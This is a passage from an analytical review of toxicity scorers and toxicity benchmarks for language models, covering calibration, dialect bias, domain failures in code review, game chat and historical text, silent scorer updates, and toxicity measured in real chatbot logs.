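Welbl and colleagues also used tweets as prompts, some in African-American English and some in what the dataset's creators call White-aligned English. The table compares the original model with the one trained on the most strictly filtered data.

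| Model | Measure | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Toxicity probability (Perspective) | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Original | Average human score | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered | Toxicity probability (Perspective) | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Filtered | Average human score | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scores the original model as clearly more toxic after prompts in African-American English, while the human scores are nearly equal. Welbl and colleagues take this as a sign of the limits of automatic evaluation.

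The two measures are on different scales, which weakens the comparison. Toxicity probability depends on the most toxic of 25 outputs, while the human score is an average over single outputs. If every output were equally likely to be flagged, probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 would mean that Perspective flagged about 5.0 and 3.5 percent of outputs, a gap of only 1.5 percentage points.

There are too few human ratings to confirm or rule out a gap of that size. They cover 100 outputs for each combination of model and dialect. For the original model, the standard errors for the two dialects are 4 and 2 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +10 points. Reliably detecting a gap of 1.5 points would take roughly 6,000 rated outputs per dialect.

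Welbl and colleagues found that toxicity classifiers flag tweets in African-American English more often, and Hartmann and colleagues cite several studies with the same result. These findings are further evidence of a dialect bias, but the test with prompts doesn't establish how much of the difference in the model's measured toxicity comes from the scorer.

### What a score of 0.9 means

Welbl and colleagues read Perspective's scores as probabilities. On this reading, a text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily more toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues similarly describe the toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts as those with an estimated probability of toxicity above 0.5.

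A scorer is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that 90 percent of texts with a score of 0.9 are toxic. A scorer can be calibrated on one population and not on another. If Perspective's scores are correct on the half-toxic dataset that Jigsaw used to normalise them, and only the prevalence differs in the target, Bayes' rule gives

odds that a text is toxic = (score / (1 − score)) × (prevalence / (1 − prevalence))

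For a score of 0.9 and a prevalence of 2 percent, the odds are 9 × (0.02 / 0.98) = 0.18, which is a probability of about 16 percent. The table gives the probability for other combinations.

| Score | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence | 0.2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 25% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 67% | 17% |

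On these assumptions, a text that scores 0.5, the most common threshold in research, is as likely to be toxic as one picked at random. If 2 percent of texts are toxic, a text needs a score of 0.98 to have a 50 percent chance of being toxic.

The correction leaves the order of the texts unchanged, so a moderator who reads the highest-scoring messages first doesn't need it, but anyone who averages the scores or counts the texts above a threshold does. It is only approximate for Perspective, because Jigsaw's note on normalisation dates from 2017 and the company has retrained the model since. It can't fix the errors a scorer makes on a particular kind of text, which are common in specialised settings.

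### Software developers

Programmers "kill" processes, "dump" data and delete "dead" code. In *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020) tested five detectors on comments from code review, in which programmers check each other's changes, and on messages from Gitter, a chat service for developers. For comparison, they used 3,000 of Jigsaw's labelled comments. The table shows the results for Perspective and for DPCNN, a neural network trained on Jigsaw's data.

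| Text | Toxic share | Perspective: precision | Perspective: sensitivity | DPCNN: precision | DPCNN: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | 33% | 76% | 99% | 90% | 83% |
| Gitter messages | 35% | 71% | 81% | 90% | 51% |
| Code review comments | 20% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 29% |

Both detectors did worst on code review, where most of Perspective's flags were wrong and DPCNN missed most of the toxic comments. Gitter messages are more informal and contain more swearing, which the detectors recognised well.

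Many false alarms came from technical terms, such as "naked pointers" in C++. Others arose because developers often call their own questions stupid, or call themselves idiots for making a mistake. The researchers did not count this as toxic, but most of the detectors flagged such words regardless of whom they referred to.

Toxic comments are rare in code review, so Sarker and colleagues took all 3,213 comments with a Perspective score above 0.5, out of about 1.34 million, and added 3,320 with lower scores. Because the sample includes every high-scoring comment, a moderator who used Perspective on these projects at that threshold could expect a precision of about 40 percent. There would be few false alarms in total, since Perspective flagged only 0.24 percent of all comments.

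The 76 percent figure, by contrast, probably far overstates Perspective's sensitivity on the full set of comments, because the sample leaves out nearly all the low-scoring ones. If just one in a thousand of those were toxic, Perspective would have missed more than 1,300 toxic comments, compared with the about 1,000 it caught.

When Sarker and colleagues retrained DPCNN on their own developer text, its F1 score on code review rose from 0.41 to 0.88. STRUDEL, a detector for developer text, takes a simpler approach and replaces technical terms with neutral words before scoring, but it had even lower precision on code review than Perspective (35 percent). Replacing these terms can also hide real abuse, because developers sometimes use "kill" or "garbage" in their non-technical sense. *Analyzing Toxicity in Open Source Software Communications* (2024) reports that a detector built for GitHub issue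 comments did not generalise to other developer text, namely code reviews and chats.

### Players in online games

On game chat, toxicity scorers err mainly by missing toxic messages. In *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023) ran Perspective, with a threshold of 0.7, on chat from three games and on Civil Comments.

| Text | Words per line | Toxic share | Precision | Sensitivity |
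|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 54.6 | 8% | 84% | 61% |
| For Honor | 4.0 | 21% | 73% | 38% |
| Rainbow Six Siege | 3.2 | 32% | 75% | 24% |
| Dota 2 | 2.4 | 24% | 11% | 1% |

A line of two or three words gives a scorer little information, especially if one is game slang. The researchers' own detector, ToxBuster, also uses earlier chat lines and information about who wrote them. This raised its F1 score from 0.77 to 0.83 on Rainbow Six Siege and from 0.82 to 0.85 on For Honor, but made little difference on the other two datasets.

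Part of Perspective's low sensitivity comes from a difference in definitions. Yang and colleagues counted spam as toxic in two of the games, but Jigsaw's definition doesn't cover it. Spam makes up 36 percent of the toxic lines in Rainbow Six Siege and 11 percent in For Honor. If none of the toxic lines Perspective caught were spam, its sensitivity to non-spam toxic lines would be about 38 percent in Rainbow Six Siege and 42 percent in For Honor, still well below the 61 percent on Civil Comments.

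The Dota 2 result is hard to trust, because flagging lines at random would have had a precision of 24 percent, more than twice Perspective's. The labels may partly explain this. Earlier researchers had labelled longer messages made of several lines, and Yang and colleagues split these back into single lines. Each line of an implicitly toxic message kept the message's label, so some lines marked as toxic may be harmless on their own.

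### Historical and scanned text

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) wanted to filter Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain texts mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries, before using it to train language models. They first tried an open toxicity classifier built for modern web text. It scored a Bible passage about which foods to eat at 0.99, and a French text quoting a 1753 inscription on a church bell at 0.97.

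They suspect that archaic language caused the first error, since the passage contains nothing violent or offensive. The bell inscription is in capital letters and full of errors from the software that turned the scanned page into text. Capitals often mean shouting in web comments, and the classifier tended to give higher scores to texts with many capitals. It also reacted to words such as "fear" and "army" in ordinary newspaper articles.

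These examples are among the highest-scoring texts, so they don't show how often the classifier was wrong. A word list would have similar problems. In one set of historical newspapers, for example, "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal. False positives matter here because little digitised historical text exists, and a filter that removes harmless pages leaves even less to train on.

### Political speech

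Political scientists have used toxicity scorers to compare how civil different politicians or news programmes are. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) tested this use on transcripts of three American television programmes from February 2019. They selected 219 excerpts of about 200 words each, and two people rated each excerpt for incivility from 1 to 10.

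| Programme | Average human rating (1 to 10) | Average Perspective score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hannity (Fox News) | 7.09 | 0.33 |
| The Rachel Maddow Show (MSNBC) | 4.97 | 0.15 |
| PBS NewsHour | 3.87 | 0.17 |

Human ratings and Perspective both ranked Hannity as the most uncivil of the three shows, but Perspective reversed the human order of Maddow and NewsHour. The researchers chose many of the excerpts for being notably civil or uncivil, so they are not a random sample. However, the same reversal appears in the full transcripts, where a human reader marked 1.2 uncivil passages per episode of Maddow and 0.3 per episode of NewsHour, while Perspective flagged 0.3 for Maddow and 1.4 for NewsHour.

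Perspective missed incivility in Maddow's programme because much of it was sarcastic. One passage mocked the president for proposing fireworks on the Fourth of July as if he had invented the custom. People rated its incivility at 7.6, but its Perspective score was 0.10. The gap arises partly because incivility includes subtler behaviour than toxicity does. Hannity's insults were easier to detect because they were more like those in online comments.

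NewsHour's scores were too high because of words that journalists need to report the news. To find these words, Hede and colleagues inserted 2,671 words from the programmes into five neutral sentences, such as "Did he say ___?" Inoffensive words that raised at least one sentence's score to 0.5 or more included "Muslim", "gay", "women", "killed", "rape" and the first name "Dick". Another 325 inoffensive words, including "children", "president" and "she", raised the average score noticeably without reaching 0.5.

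Small increases like these rarely matter to a moderator who looks only at high scores, but they can distort an average over a whole programme, where the real differences may be just as small. Perspective's scores hardly varied among excerpts that people rated below 6, which included most of what PBS broadcast.

Perspective also performed poorly on tweets by members of Congress, which are closer to its training data. Hartmann and colleagues report a 2025 study by Gervais, Dye and Chin in which its F1 score for incivility was at most 0.33, whichever threshold the researchers chose.

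### Long texts and other languages

Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and that Jigsaw's documentation did not mention the limit. In English, 501 characters is roughly 85 words. If the limit already applied when Hede and colleagues did their study, more than half of each excerpt went unscored.

The limit also matters for language models, which now often write several paragraphs. A reply that starts politely and ends with an insult could get a low score. PolygloToxicityPrompts allows outputs of up to 512 tokens, or around 2,000 characters in English, so its toxicity scores for longer outputs may depend mainly on how they begin. The original RealToxicityPrompts protocol avoids this problem because its outputs are only 20 tokens long, or about 80 characters.

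Scores are not comparable across languages either. Perspective supported 18 languages, and Hartmann and colleagues cite one study in which German text got higher scores than comparable text in other languages. In another study, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A company that used a single threshold worldwide could therefore flag too much text in one language and too little in another. The cause of these differences would be hard to find because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data in each language.

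### When the scorer itself changes

Perspective's scores for the same text could also change from one year to the next. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers and told users it couldn't announce every update. Retraining was reasonable because new slurs and coded insults keep appearing, but it meant that a difference between two studies' results could come from the scorer instead of the models being tested.

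Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, when the original scores were more than two years old. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The paper reports a net fall of 49 percent in toxic prompts, though the counts in its table give 46 percent. The change was largest at the top of the scale, where the number of full sentences fell from 25,000 to about 5,000, so the benchmark no longer had equal numbers of sentences across the toxicity scale.

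The newer version's lower scores may reflect fewer false alarms rather than worse performance, but the study did not compare either version with human labels. Either way, researchers could no longer compare results from different dates.

The same team rescored HELM's outputs in April 2023, less than six months after the benchmark began running. The toxicity rate changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking, some only because others had moved past them. The least toxic models were barely affected. Recently added models kept their scores, while most older models with noticeable changes now scored as less toxic. Some models had therefore ranked lower than others only because HELM had tested them earlier.

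The scorer update also changed results for methods that reduce toxicity. The expected maximum toxicity of one such method, UDDIA, fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent only a few months after the original figure was published. Other methods' scores fell by different amounts, so their relative positions changed too.

Rescoring only the outputs creates another error. Many studies keep the original labels for the prompts, so their "toxic" group still includes thousands of prompts that the newer version of the scorer scores as non-toxic. These prompts lead to less toxic outputs on average. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both prompts and outputs, the models looked more toxic than when only the outputs were rescored.

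In the developer study, Sarker and colleagues selected 3,213 code review comments because Perspective scored them above 0.5, but the precision and sensitivity they report imply that it flagged only about 2,500 when they tested it. An update may explain this difference too, but this is a guess because they don't discuss it.

With Perspective about to close, Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 77 public datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, PolygloToxicityPrompts, Civil Comments and HateDay. They sent Perspective about 6.2 million texts between May and August 2026 and obtained scores for 5.9 million. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective does not support. The archive contains scores for toxicity and five related attributes, along with the date of each query. It does not include the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets.

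The archive preserves one late version of Perspective, so it can't reproduce the scores behind older papers. But a researcher who tests a model in 2027 with a different scorer can run that scorer on the archived texts and compare its results with Perspective's. The differences may not hold for the new model's outputs, because the archived texts come from other sources.

### Replacement scorers

Jigsaw says there are various tools inspired by Perspective, but it doesn't recommend one. Hartmann and colleagues compared the main candidates against a list of requirements but didn't test their accuracy. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and therefore shares Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages and, according to its documentation, tends to flag swearing whatever the tone. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed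 categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, much as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

Open guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models trained to check text against a written policy, which the user can edit. A software company could state in the policy that "killing" a process is harmless, and a game publisher could decide whether spam counts. This makes it easier to adapt the models to a domain that defines toxicity differently. But changing the policy can change the scores, as retraining does, so researchers have to publish the policy's exact wording along with the model version.

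Downloadable models avoid silent updates, because anyone can keep a copy and rerun it years later, but this doesn't make them more consistent across domains. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Detoxify caught 76 percent of toxic texts in Civil Comments, its training data, but only 50 percent in For Honor, 30 percent in Rainbow Six Siege and 3 percent in Dota 2. It was more sensitive than Perspective on all four, but its performance dropped in much the same way.

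General-purpose language models can also score toxicity, and some of their errors resemble those of older scorers. *Critical Perspectives* (2023) tested both kinds on 18 harmless comments that contained swearwords. Perspective flagged all 18, and GPT-3, prompted with a few examples, flagged 15. In *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025), GPT-3.5 flagged "The cancer lancer", a nickname for a Dota 2 character, apparently because of the word "cancer". It also flagged a neutral question, with one word replaced by asterisks, about someone's choice of characters. Its false alarms were more frequent than its misses, the reverse of Perspective's pattern on game chat. *Analyzing Toxicity in Open Source Software Communications* cites a study in which language models had trouble with passive-aggressive remarks between developers.

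Toxicity ratings also depend on which language model assigns them. When Arnett and colleagues compared three models' ratings of a few historical passages with human ratings, GPT-3.5 tended to rate toxicity too low and Claude 3 Haiku too high. Llama 3.1 came closest to the human ratings, so they used it to label 2 million texts. All the models they tried were very sensitive to descriptions of violence, even in passages that didn't endorse it. Adding examples to the prompt raised the ratings, sometimes wrongly.

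All of these judges are several generations behind current models, which may well know more game slang and handle old newspapers better. Newer guard models may also be more consistent across domains, but a high score on online comments doesn't establish that. A fairer test would run one model with one fixed policy on human-labelled samples from several domains, and report sensitivity and the false positive rate for each. Switching to a replacement that hasn't passed such a test could make results worse, since Perspective often did better than academic detectors on the ordinary tweets in HateDay. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible, and otherwise a calibrated open model.

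## Whether a language model's toxicity rate holds in other tasks and in use

Suppose a company picks a model with a low toxicity rate on RealToxicityPrompts and uses it to summarise customer complaints. The benchmark had the model continue sentences from web pages, so the task, the text and its writers have all changed. A few researchers have changed a benchmark's task or subject matter to see how this affects toxicity rates. Others have studied logs of people's conversations with chatbots.

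### Five models, four benchmarks and two changes

Gugg and colleagues ran five models on four benchmarks, first in roughly the usual way and then with one change at a time. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama2-7B-Chat, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, all several generations behind current ones.

The researchers took 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, keeping the benchmark's mix of toxic and non-toxic prompts. ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements about minority groups, some hateful and some neutral. HarmBench contains requests for help with harmful acts, and DoNotAnswer contains questions that a model should refuse. The Perspective classifier scores the outputs for RealToxicityPrompts, and another classifier, trained on toxic language, scores those for ToxiGen. A third classifier detects whether the model carried out the harmful request in HarmBench,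 and a fourth detects whether it refused the question in DoNotAnswer. Only RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen therefore measure toxicity in the usual sense.

The researchers changed the task by telling the models to summarise each prompt instead of responding to it. They changed the domain by having GPT-4o rewrite each prompt for finance, social media, sports or chemical engineering, and the models responded to the rewritten version. The table shows the percentage of responses that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more, for toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

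| Model | Original | Summary | Social media | Sports | Finance | Chemical engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Mistral | 5.9 | 24.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.2 | 18.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | 3.2 | 21.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 | 17.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The margins of error imply only about 220 toxic prompts, so 0.5 percent is one response and 5.9 percent is 13. Llama 2's drop from 13 flagged responses to 8 could easily be due to chance, but the increases for the other four models are far too large to be.

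Gugg and colleagues mostly discuss odds ratios, which don't show how small some of these numbers are. For summarisation, they use a paired odds ratio, which divides the number of prompts flagged only in the original task by the number flagged only in the summary task. A value below 1 means summarising led to more flags. For the toxic prompts, they give a range of 0.03 to 0.26. The 0.03 is presumably for Qwen2, which went from 1 flagged response to 39. Llama 2's ratio must be above 1 if its rate fell as the table shows, so the range can't cover all five models.

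### Why summaries score higher

On the other benchmarks, switching to summarising raised some rates a lot and lowered others a lot. The next table gives the percentage of responses that each benchmark's classifier labelled harmful before and after the switch. For DoNotAnswer, it gives the percentage that the classifier did not label as refusals.

| Model | ToxiGen, hateful statements | HarmBench | DoNotAnswer |
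|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0 → 2.4 | 3.5 → 2.0 | 3.4 → 22.6 |
| Mistral | 1.4 → 34.3 | 89.0 → 13.0 | 25.1 → 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.5 → 29.0 | 39.0 → 25.0 | 8.0 → 62.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.8 → 28.5 | 31.5 → 29.5 | 3.0 → 34.5 |
| Qwen2 | 0.0 → 19.8 | 17.5 → 11.5 | 2.4 → 44.7 |

Gugg and colleagues argue that a well-aligned model should avoid reproducing harmful content even in a summary, and that ordinary safety tests miss cases where models do reproduce it. But they instructed the models to capture the core intent of the input without adding, omitting or rephrasing anything, so a model that followed the instructions had to repeat any slurs in the input.

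The pattern across benchmarks fits this explanation. A faithful summary of a hateful statement is usually hateful, so the ToxiGen rates rise. A summary of a request for help with a crime provides no help, so the HarmBench rates fall. A summary of a question isn't a refusal, so the DoNotAnswer classifier probably counts it as an answer. Much of the change may therefore come from what each classifier detects, even if the models are no less safe when they summarise.

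The models did soften the text to some extent. The highest toxicity rate in the experiment was 24.4 percent, whereas a model that copied every toxic prompt word for word would have had a rate of about 53 percent. The other prompts no longer scored 0.5 or more with the version of Perspective that Pozzobon and colleagues used in 2023, because Jigsaw had updated the scorer.

Whether a toxic summary is a fault depends on what the summary is for. A support manager probably wants to know that a customer was abusive, but "The customer insulted the agent" would convey that without repeating the insult. To find out how much of the increase comes from the instructions, researchers could run the same prompts with an added instruction to describe any abuse without repeating it. They could also show people each summary next to its input and ask whether the summary adds to the toxicity, as Welbl and colleagues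 did for continuations. If the rates dropped back under the new instruction and few summaries added toxicity, the increase would have come from the models following their original instructions.

### Why rewritten prompts score lower

Averaged over the five models, the rate on toxic prompts fell from 3.7 percent to 2.2 percent for social media, 1.5 percent for sports, 0.8 percent for finance and 0.5 percent for chemical engineering. Gugg and colleagues use a different odds ratio here. It divides the odds of a harmless classification in the new domain by the odds in the original, so values above 1 mean fewer flags. The ratios calculated from the averages are about 1.7, 2.6, 4.7 and 8.

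Results on the other benchmarks changed less consistently. DoNotAnswer results barely changed, with odds ratios between 0.70 and 1.07. For HarmBench, the paper's text and tables are inconsistent. According to the text, most domains had almost no effect, but in the table Mistral's rate falls from 89 to 15 percent in finance, and GPT-3.5's from 39 to 7.5 percent. The HarmBench finance results are therefore best left aside. The text also reports that neutral ToxiGen statements were classified as harmful more often in finance and chemical engineering, with odds ratios of about 7.2. However, an odds ratio of 7.2 is a decrease on the paper's scale, and its table shows rates of zero in both domains.

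Gugg and colleagues conclude that current classifiers often underestimate harm expressed in domain-specific language. This is plausible, given how badly Perspective did on code review and game chat. But the share of outputs flagged as toxic would also fall if GPT-4o had softened the prompts or the models had responded to the new prompts with less toxic text.

GPT-4o probably softened the toxic prompts when it rewrote them, because it had to preserve the malicious intent while using phrasing that fits the domain, and swearing is out of place in a field such as chemical engineering. The researchers had another language model, Claude 3 Haiku, compare each rewritten prompt with the original. On average, it rated the overall quality of the rewritten toxic prompts between 4.0 and 4.3 out of 5. However, these ratings focus on intent, while Perspective scores depend strongly on individual words.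 The researchers don't report Perspective scores for the rewritten prompts, which would have been an easy way to check for softening.

If Perspective catches 80 percent of toxic responses to the original prompts and has no false alarms, the formula for the flagged share gives a toxicity rate of 4.6 percent for those prompts. The 0.8 percent flagged in finance could mean that only 1 percent of responses there are toxic and Perspective works as well as before, or that 4.6 percent are still toxic and Perspective catches only 17 percent of them.

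Human labels would separate these. Raters who don't know which version they are reading would label the original prompts, the rewritten prompts and the responses to both:

- If the rewritten prompts are less toxic, GPT-4o softened them.
- If the prompts are equally toxic but the responses are not, the models behaved differently in the new domain.
- If the responses are equally toxic but Perspective flags fewer of them, the scorer is missing toxicity.

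More than one of these explanations could be true. The five models gave about 1,100 responses to toxic finance prompts. About 50 of these would be toxic if Perspective is the cause, and about 11 if Perspective works as before. One or two people could read all the responses in a few days.

Even then, the result would apply to abuse that GPT-4o has reworded in financial terms. The messages people send to a bank have a different mix of topics and probably a much lower share of abuse.

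### How far the classifiers agree

Gugg and colleagues also ran all four classifiers on every response and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two classifiers agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Most pairs scored below 0.2. The highest value was 0.38, between the HarmBench and DoNotAnswer classifiers on HarmBench responses. On RealToxicityPrompts, kappa was 0.33 between Perspective and the ToxiGen classifier, but 0.006 between Perspective and the DoNotAnswer classifier.

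The last figure is unsurprising, because one classifier detects rude language and the other detects refusals. Kappa is also low whenever two classifiers flag very different shares of the texts. If one flagged 3 percent of responses and the other 50 percent, kappa could be at most 0.06, even if the second flagged everything the first did. The 0.33 is more informative, since Perspective and the ToxiGen classifier are both meant to detect toxic language. A model's toxicity rate from one is a poor guide to its rate from the other.

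### Which rankings survived

The paper doesn't check whether the models keep their order by toxicity rate, but its tables show that they mostly did when prompts from RealToxicityPrompts were rewritten for four domains. Llama 2 had the highest rate in all four, and Mistral came second, tied with Qwen2 in chemical engineering. Of the ten possible pairs of models, eight had different rates on the original toxic prompts. None of these eight pairs changed order in finance, sports or social media, and two did in chemical engineering, each because of a single response. Toxicity rates fell by up to a factor of eight, but a team choosing between these models would have reached much the same decision.

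Switching to summaries changed the models' order more. Llama 2 went from the joint highest rate to by far the lowest, while the other four models kept their order, apart from one pair that was originally tied. The reversal between Llama 2 and Qwen2 is unlikely to be chance, since Llama 2 had 13 flagged responses to Qwen2's 1 in the original task, but 8 to Qwen2's 39 in the summaries. On HarmBench, Mistral went from the most harmful of the five models to the middle. Across all four benchmarks, 26 of the 40 model pairs kept their order, 11 reversed and 3 were tied in the original task. For RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, these counts use only toxic or hateful inputs.

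Llama 2's low toxicity rate on summaries may not make it a good choice for summarising. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the same model refused nearly all requests to check messages for harmful content. If it also refused to summarise toxic prompts, its toxicity rate would be low, but it would be of little use to a company that needs summaries of angry complaints. Comparisons of models on this task should therefore report refusals alongside toxicity.

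### What people ask chatbots

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied what people type to chatbots, which is rarely the first half of a sentence from a web page. They took a random sample of opening messages that people had sent to a free online demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, during two weeks in spring 2023. Four researchers labelled the messages but skipped many with very low Perspective scores, counting these as harmless. Of the 10,166 messages, 7.1 percent were toxic. The researchers also labelled 1.75 percent as jailbreaking, which means trying to trick a model into producing content it would normally refuse to write.

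Most comments on a news site state an opinion, while messages to a chatbot tend to be questions or instructions. "Write a funny speech about why my neighbour's religion is disgusting" contains no swearing and reads like an ordinary request, but the user wants toxic text. Detectors trained on comments miss many such messages. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught 2.7 percent of the toxic messages in the test set, although 91 percent of its flags were correct. It would therefore flag about 0.2 percent of all messages, and a company relying on it would underestimate the share of toxic messages more than thirtyfold.

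Lin and colleagues also trained the same small language model on several datasets and tested it on their chatbot messages. The table gives percentages.

| Training data | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | 57 | 19 | 28 |
| ToxiGen | 20 | 61 | 31 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 37 | 68 | 48 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse aimed at chatbots) | 60 | 47 | 52 |
| ToxicChat | 76 | 69 | 72 |

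The version trained on RealToxicityPrompts caught nearly as many toxic messages as the one trained on ToxicChat, but raised more than five times as many false alarms for each one it caught. Training on six other datasets together gave an F1 score of 43, lower than training on ConvAbuse alone, so adding more data from elsewhere did not help as much as using messages to a chatbot. Part of ToxicChat's advantage comes from using the same definition of toxicity in training and testing.

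These results also limit what reweighting can do. Combining the rates for toxic and non-toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, using a toxic share of 7.1 percent, would not account for the difference between a toxic instruction to a chatbot and a toxic half-sentence. A model may refuse one and complete the other.

### Real prompts, chosen for the worst responses

Some researchers have built prompt sets from real conversations to avoid this problem. For *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Luong, Le and colleagues (2024) started with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations described by Zheng and colleagues. They kept 6,571 opening prompts whose responses a hate speech detector had flagged, and had five open models answer them. They scored the answers with Perspective for toxicity and five related attributes, then kept the 1,000 prompts that drew the highest-ranking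 answers for each attribute. Many prompts were selected for more than one attribute, so the final set, called TET, has 2,546 prompts.

Real people typed the prompts, but the prompts amount to about a quarter of a percent of the conversations and were picked because they draw toxic answers. A model's score on TET therefore describes its behaviour on unusually provocative requests. The selection may also be unfair to five of the tested models, because Luong and colleagues used them to choose the prompts and then tested them with the same scorer. Their toxicity scores are probably too high relative to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which were not used in the selection.

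For comparison, the researchers built a set of ToxiGen prompts with a similar distribution of toxicity scores. Each prompt gives the model seven statements about a minority group to respond to. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100, which appear to be average Perspective scores.

| Model | TET | ToxiGen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 23.0 | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 24.4 | 5.3 |
| Orca2-7B | 41.8 | 8.3 |
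| Zephyr-7B | 53.9 | 18.5 |

All four models have much higher toxicity scores on TET than on the ToxiGen prompts, even though the two sets of prompts are rated about equally toxic. Orca 2's score is five times as high on TET, while Llama 2's is only twice as high. Llama 2 is the least toxic of the four on TET but the third least toxic on ToxiGen.

Model rankings can differ even within TET. On the 97 prompts that follow one jailbreak template, ChatGPT has a toxicity score of 58.3 and Orca 2 has 25.8, the reverse of their order on the whole set. A model's rank therefore depends partly on which jailbreaks were popular on the website when people had these conversations.

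### Toxicity in chat logs

Logs of ordinary conversations should better show how often toxicity occurs in use. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share their conversations, and collected about a million between April 2023 and May 2024. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public through share links, some as recent as October 2025. The table shows the percentage of messages that OpenAI's moderation service flagged. The ShareChat figures come from Yan and colleagues, and the others from Zhao and colleagues.

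| Dataset | Where the conversations come from | User messages | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Shared ChatGPT conversations | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced conversations | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| ShareChat | Share links from five services | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Free website for trying out models | 3.08 | 4.12 |
| WildChat | Free access to ChatGPT | 6.05 | 5.18 |

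The shares for user messages differ almost fortyfold. None of these datasets is a natural sample of chatbot use. WildChat's users needed no account, which presumably appealed to people who wanted to write things they would not put their name to. ShareChat contains only conversations that people chose to make public. The LMSYS-Chat-1M figures are also imprecise, because Zhao and colleagues calculated them from a sample of 1,000.

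A few people can account for many of the flags. Zhao and colleagues found one jailbreak prompt for erotic writing 3,903 times in WildChat, from only 211 users. Most of the flagged content is also not toxic in Jigsaw's sense. Sexual content accounts for 88.5 percent of the flagged user messages in WildChat, and a sexual story need not be rude to anyone. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues found that 5.4 percent of conversations had at least one flagged message, but only 2.1 percent had one flagged for harassment and 0.4 percent for hate. These narrower figures are more relevant to a company concerned with insults.

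The measured toxicity rate also depends on the scorer. In WildChat, Detoxify flagged 8.1 percent of user messages and OpenAI's service flagged 6.05 percent, but only 3.7 percent were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one scorer had flagged and found most of the flags to be correct, which suggests that each scorer misses many toxic messages. In ShareChat, even which chatbot's replies rate as most toxic depends on the scorer. Detoxify flagged 6.4 percent of Claude's replies and 3.7 percent of Grok's, while OpenAI's service flagged 3.1 percent of Claude's and 6.3 percent of Grok's. The Claude sample is small, with 946 conversations.

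### Different models attract different users

Although the conversations in such logs are real, how often a model's replies are flagged isn't a reliable basis for ranking models, because users choose what to write and often which model to write to. The percentages in this table come from counts that Zheng and colleagues published for several models.

| Model | Conversations with a flagged user message | Conversations with a flagged reply | Second column as a share of the first |
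|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 2.8% | 0.2% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.3% | 1.2% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 30% |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.2% | 2.7% | 85% |
| Vicuna-33B | 22.8% | 21.6% | 95% |

Vicuna-33B had flagged replies in eight times as many conversations as the smaller Vicuna model, but its users also sent flagged messages in seven times as many. GPT-4 had flagged replies in slightly more conversations than GPT-3.5, but far fewer relative to the number of conversations with flagged user messages. This correction is crude because some flagged messages are more provocative than others. When Zheng and colleagues gave six models the same 50 jailbreak conversations, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each produced flagged responses to 34 percent of them.

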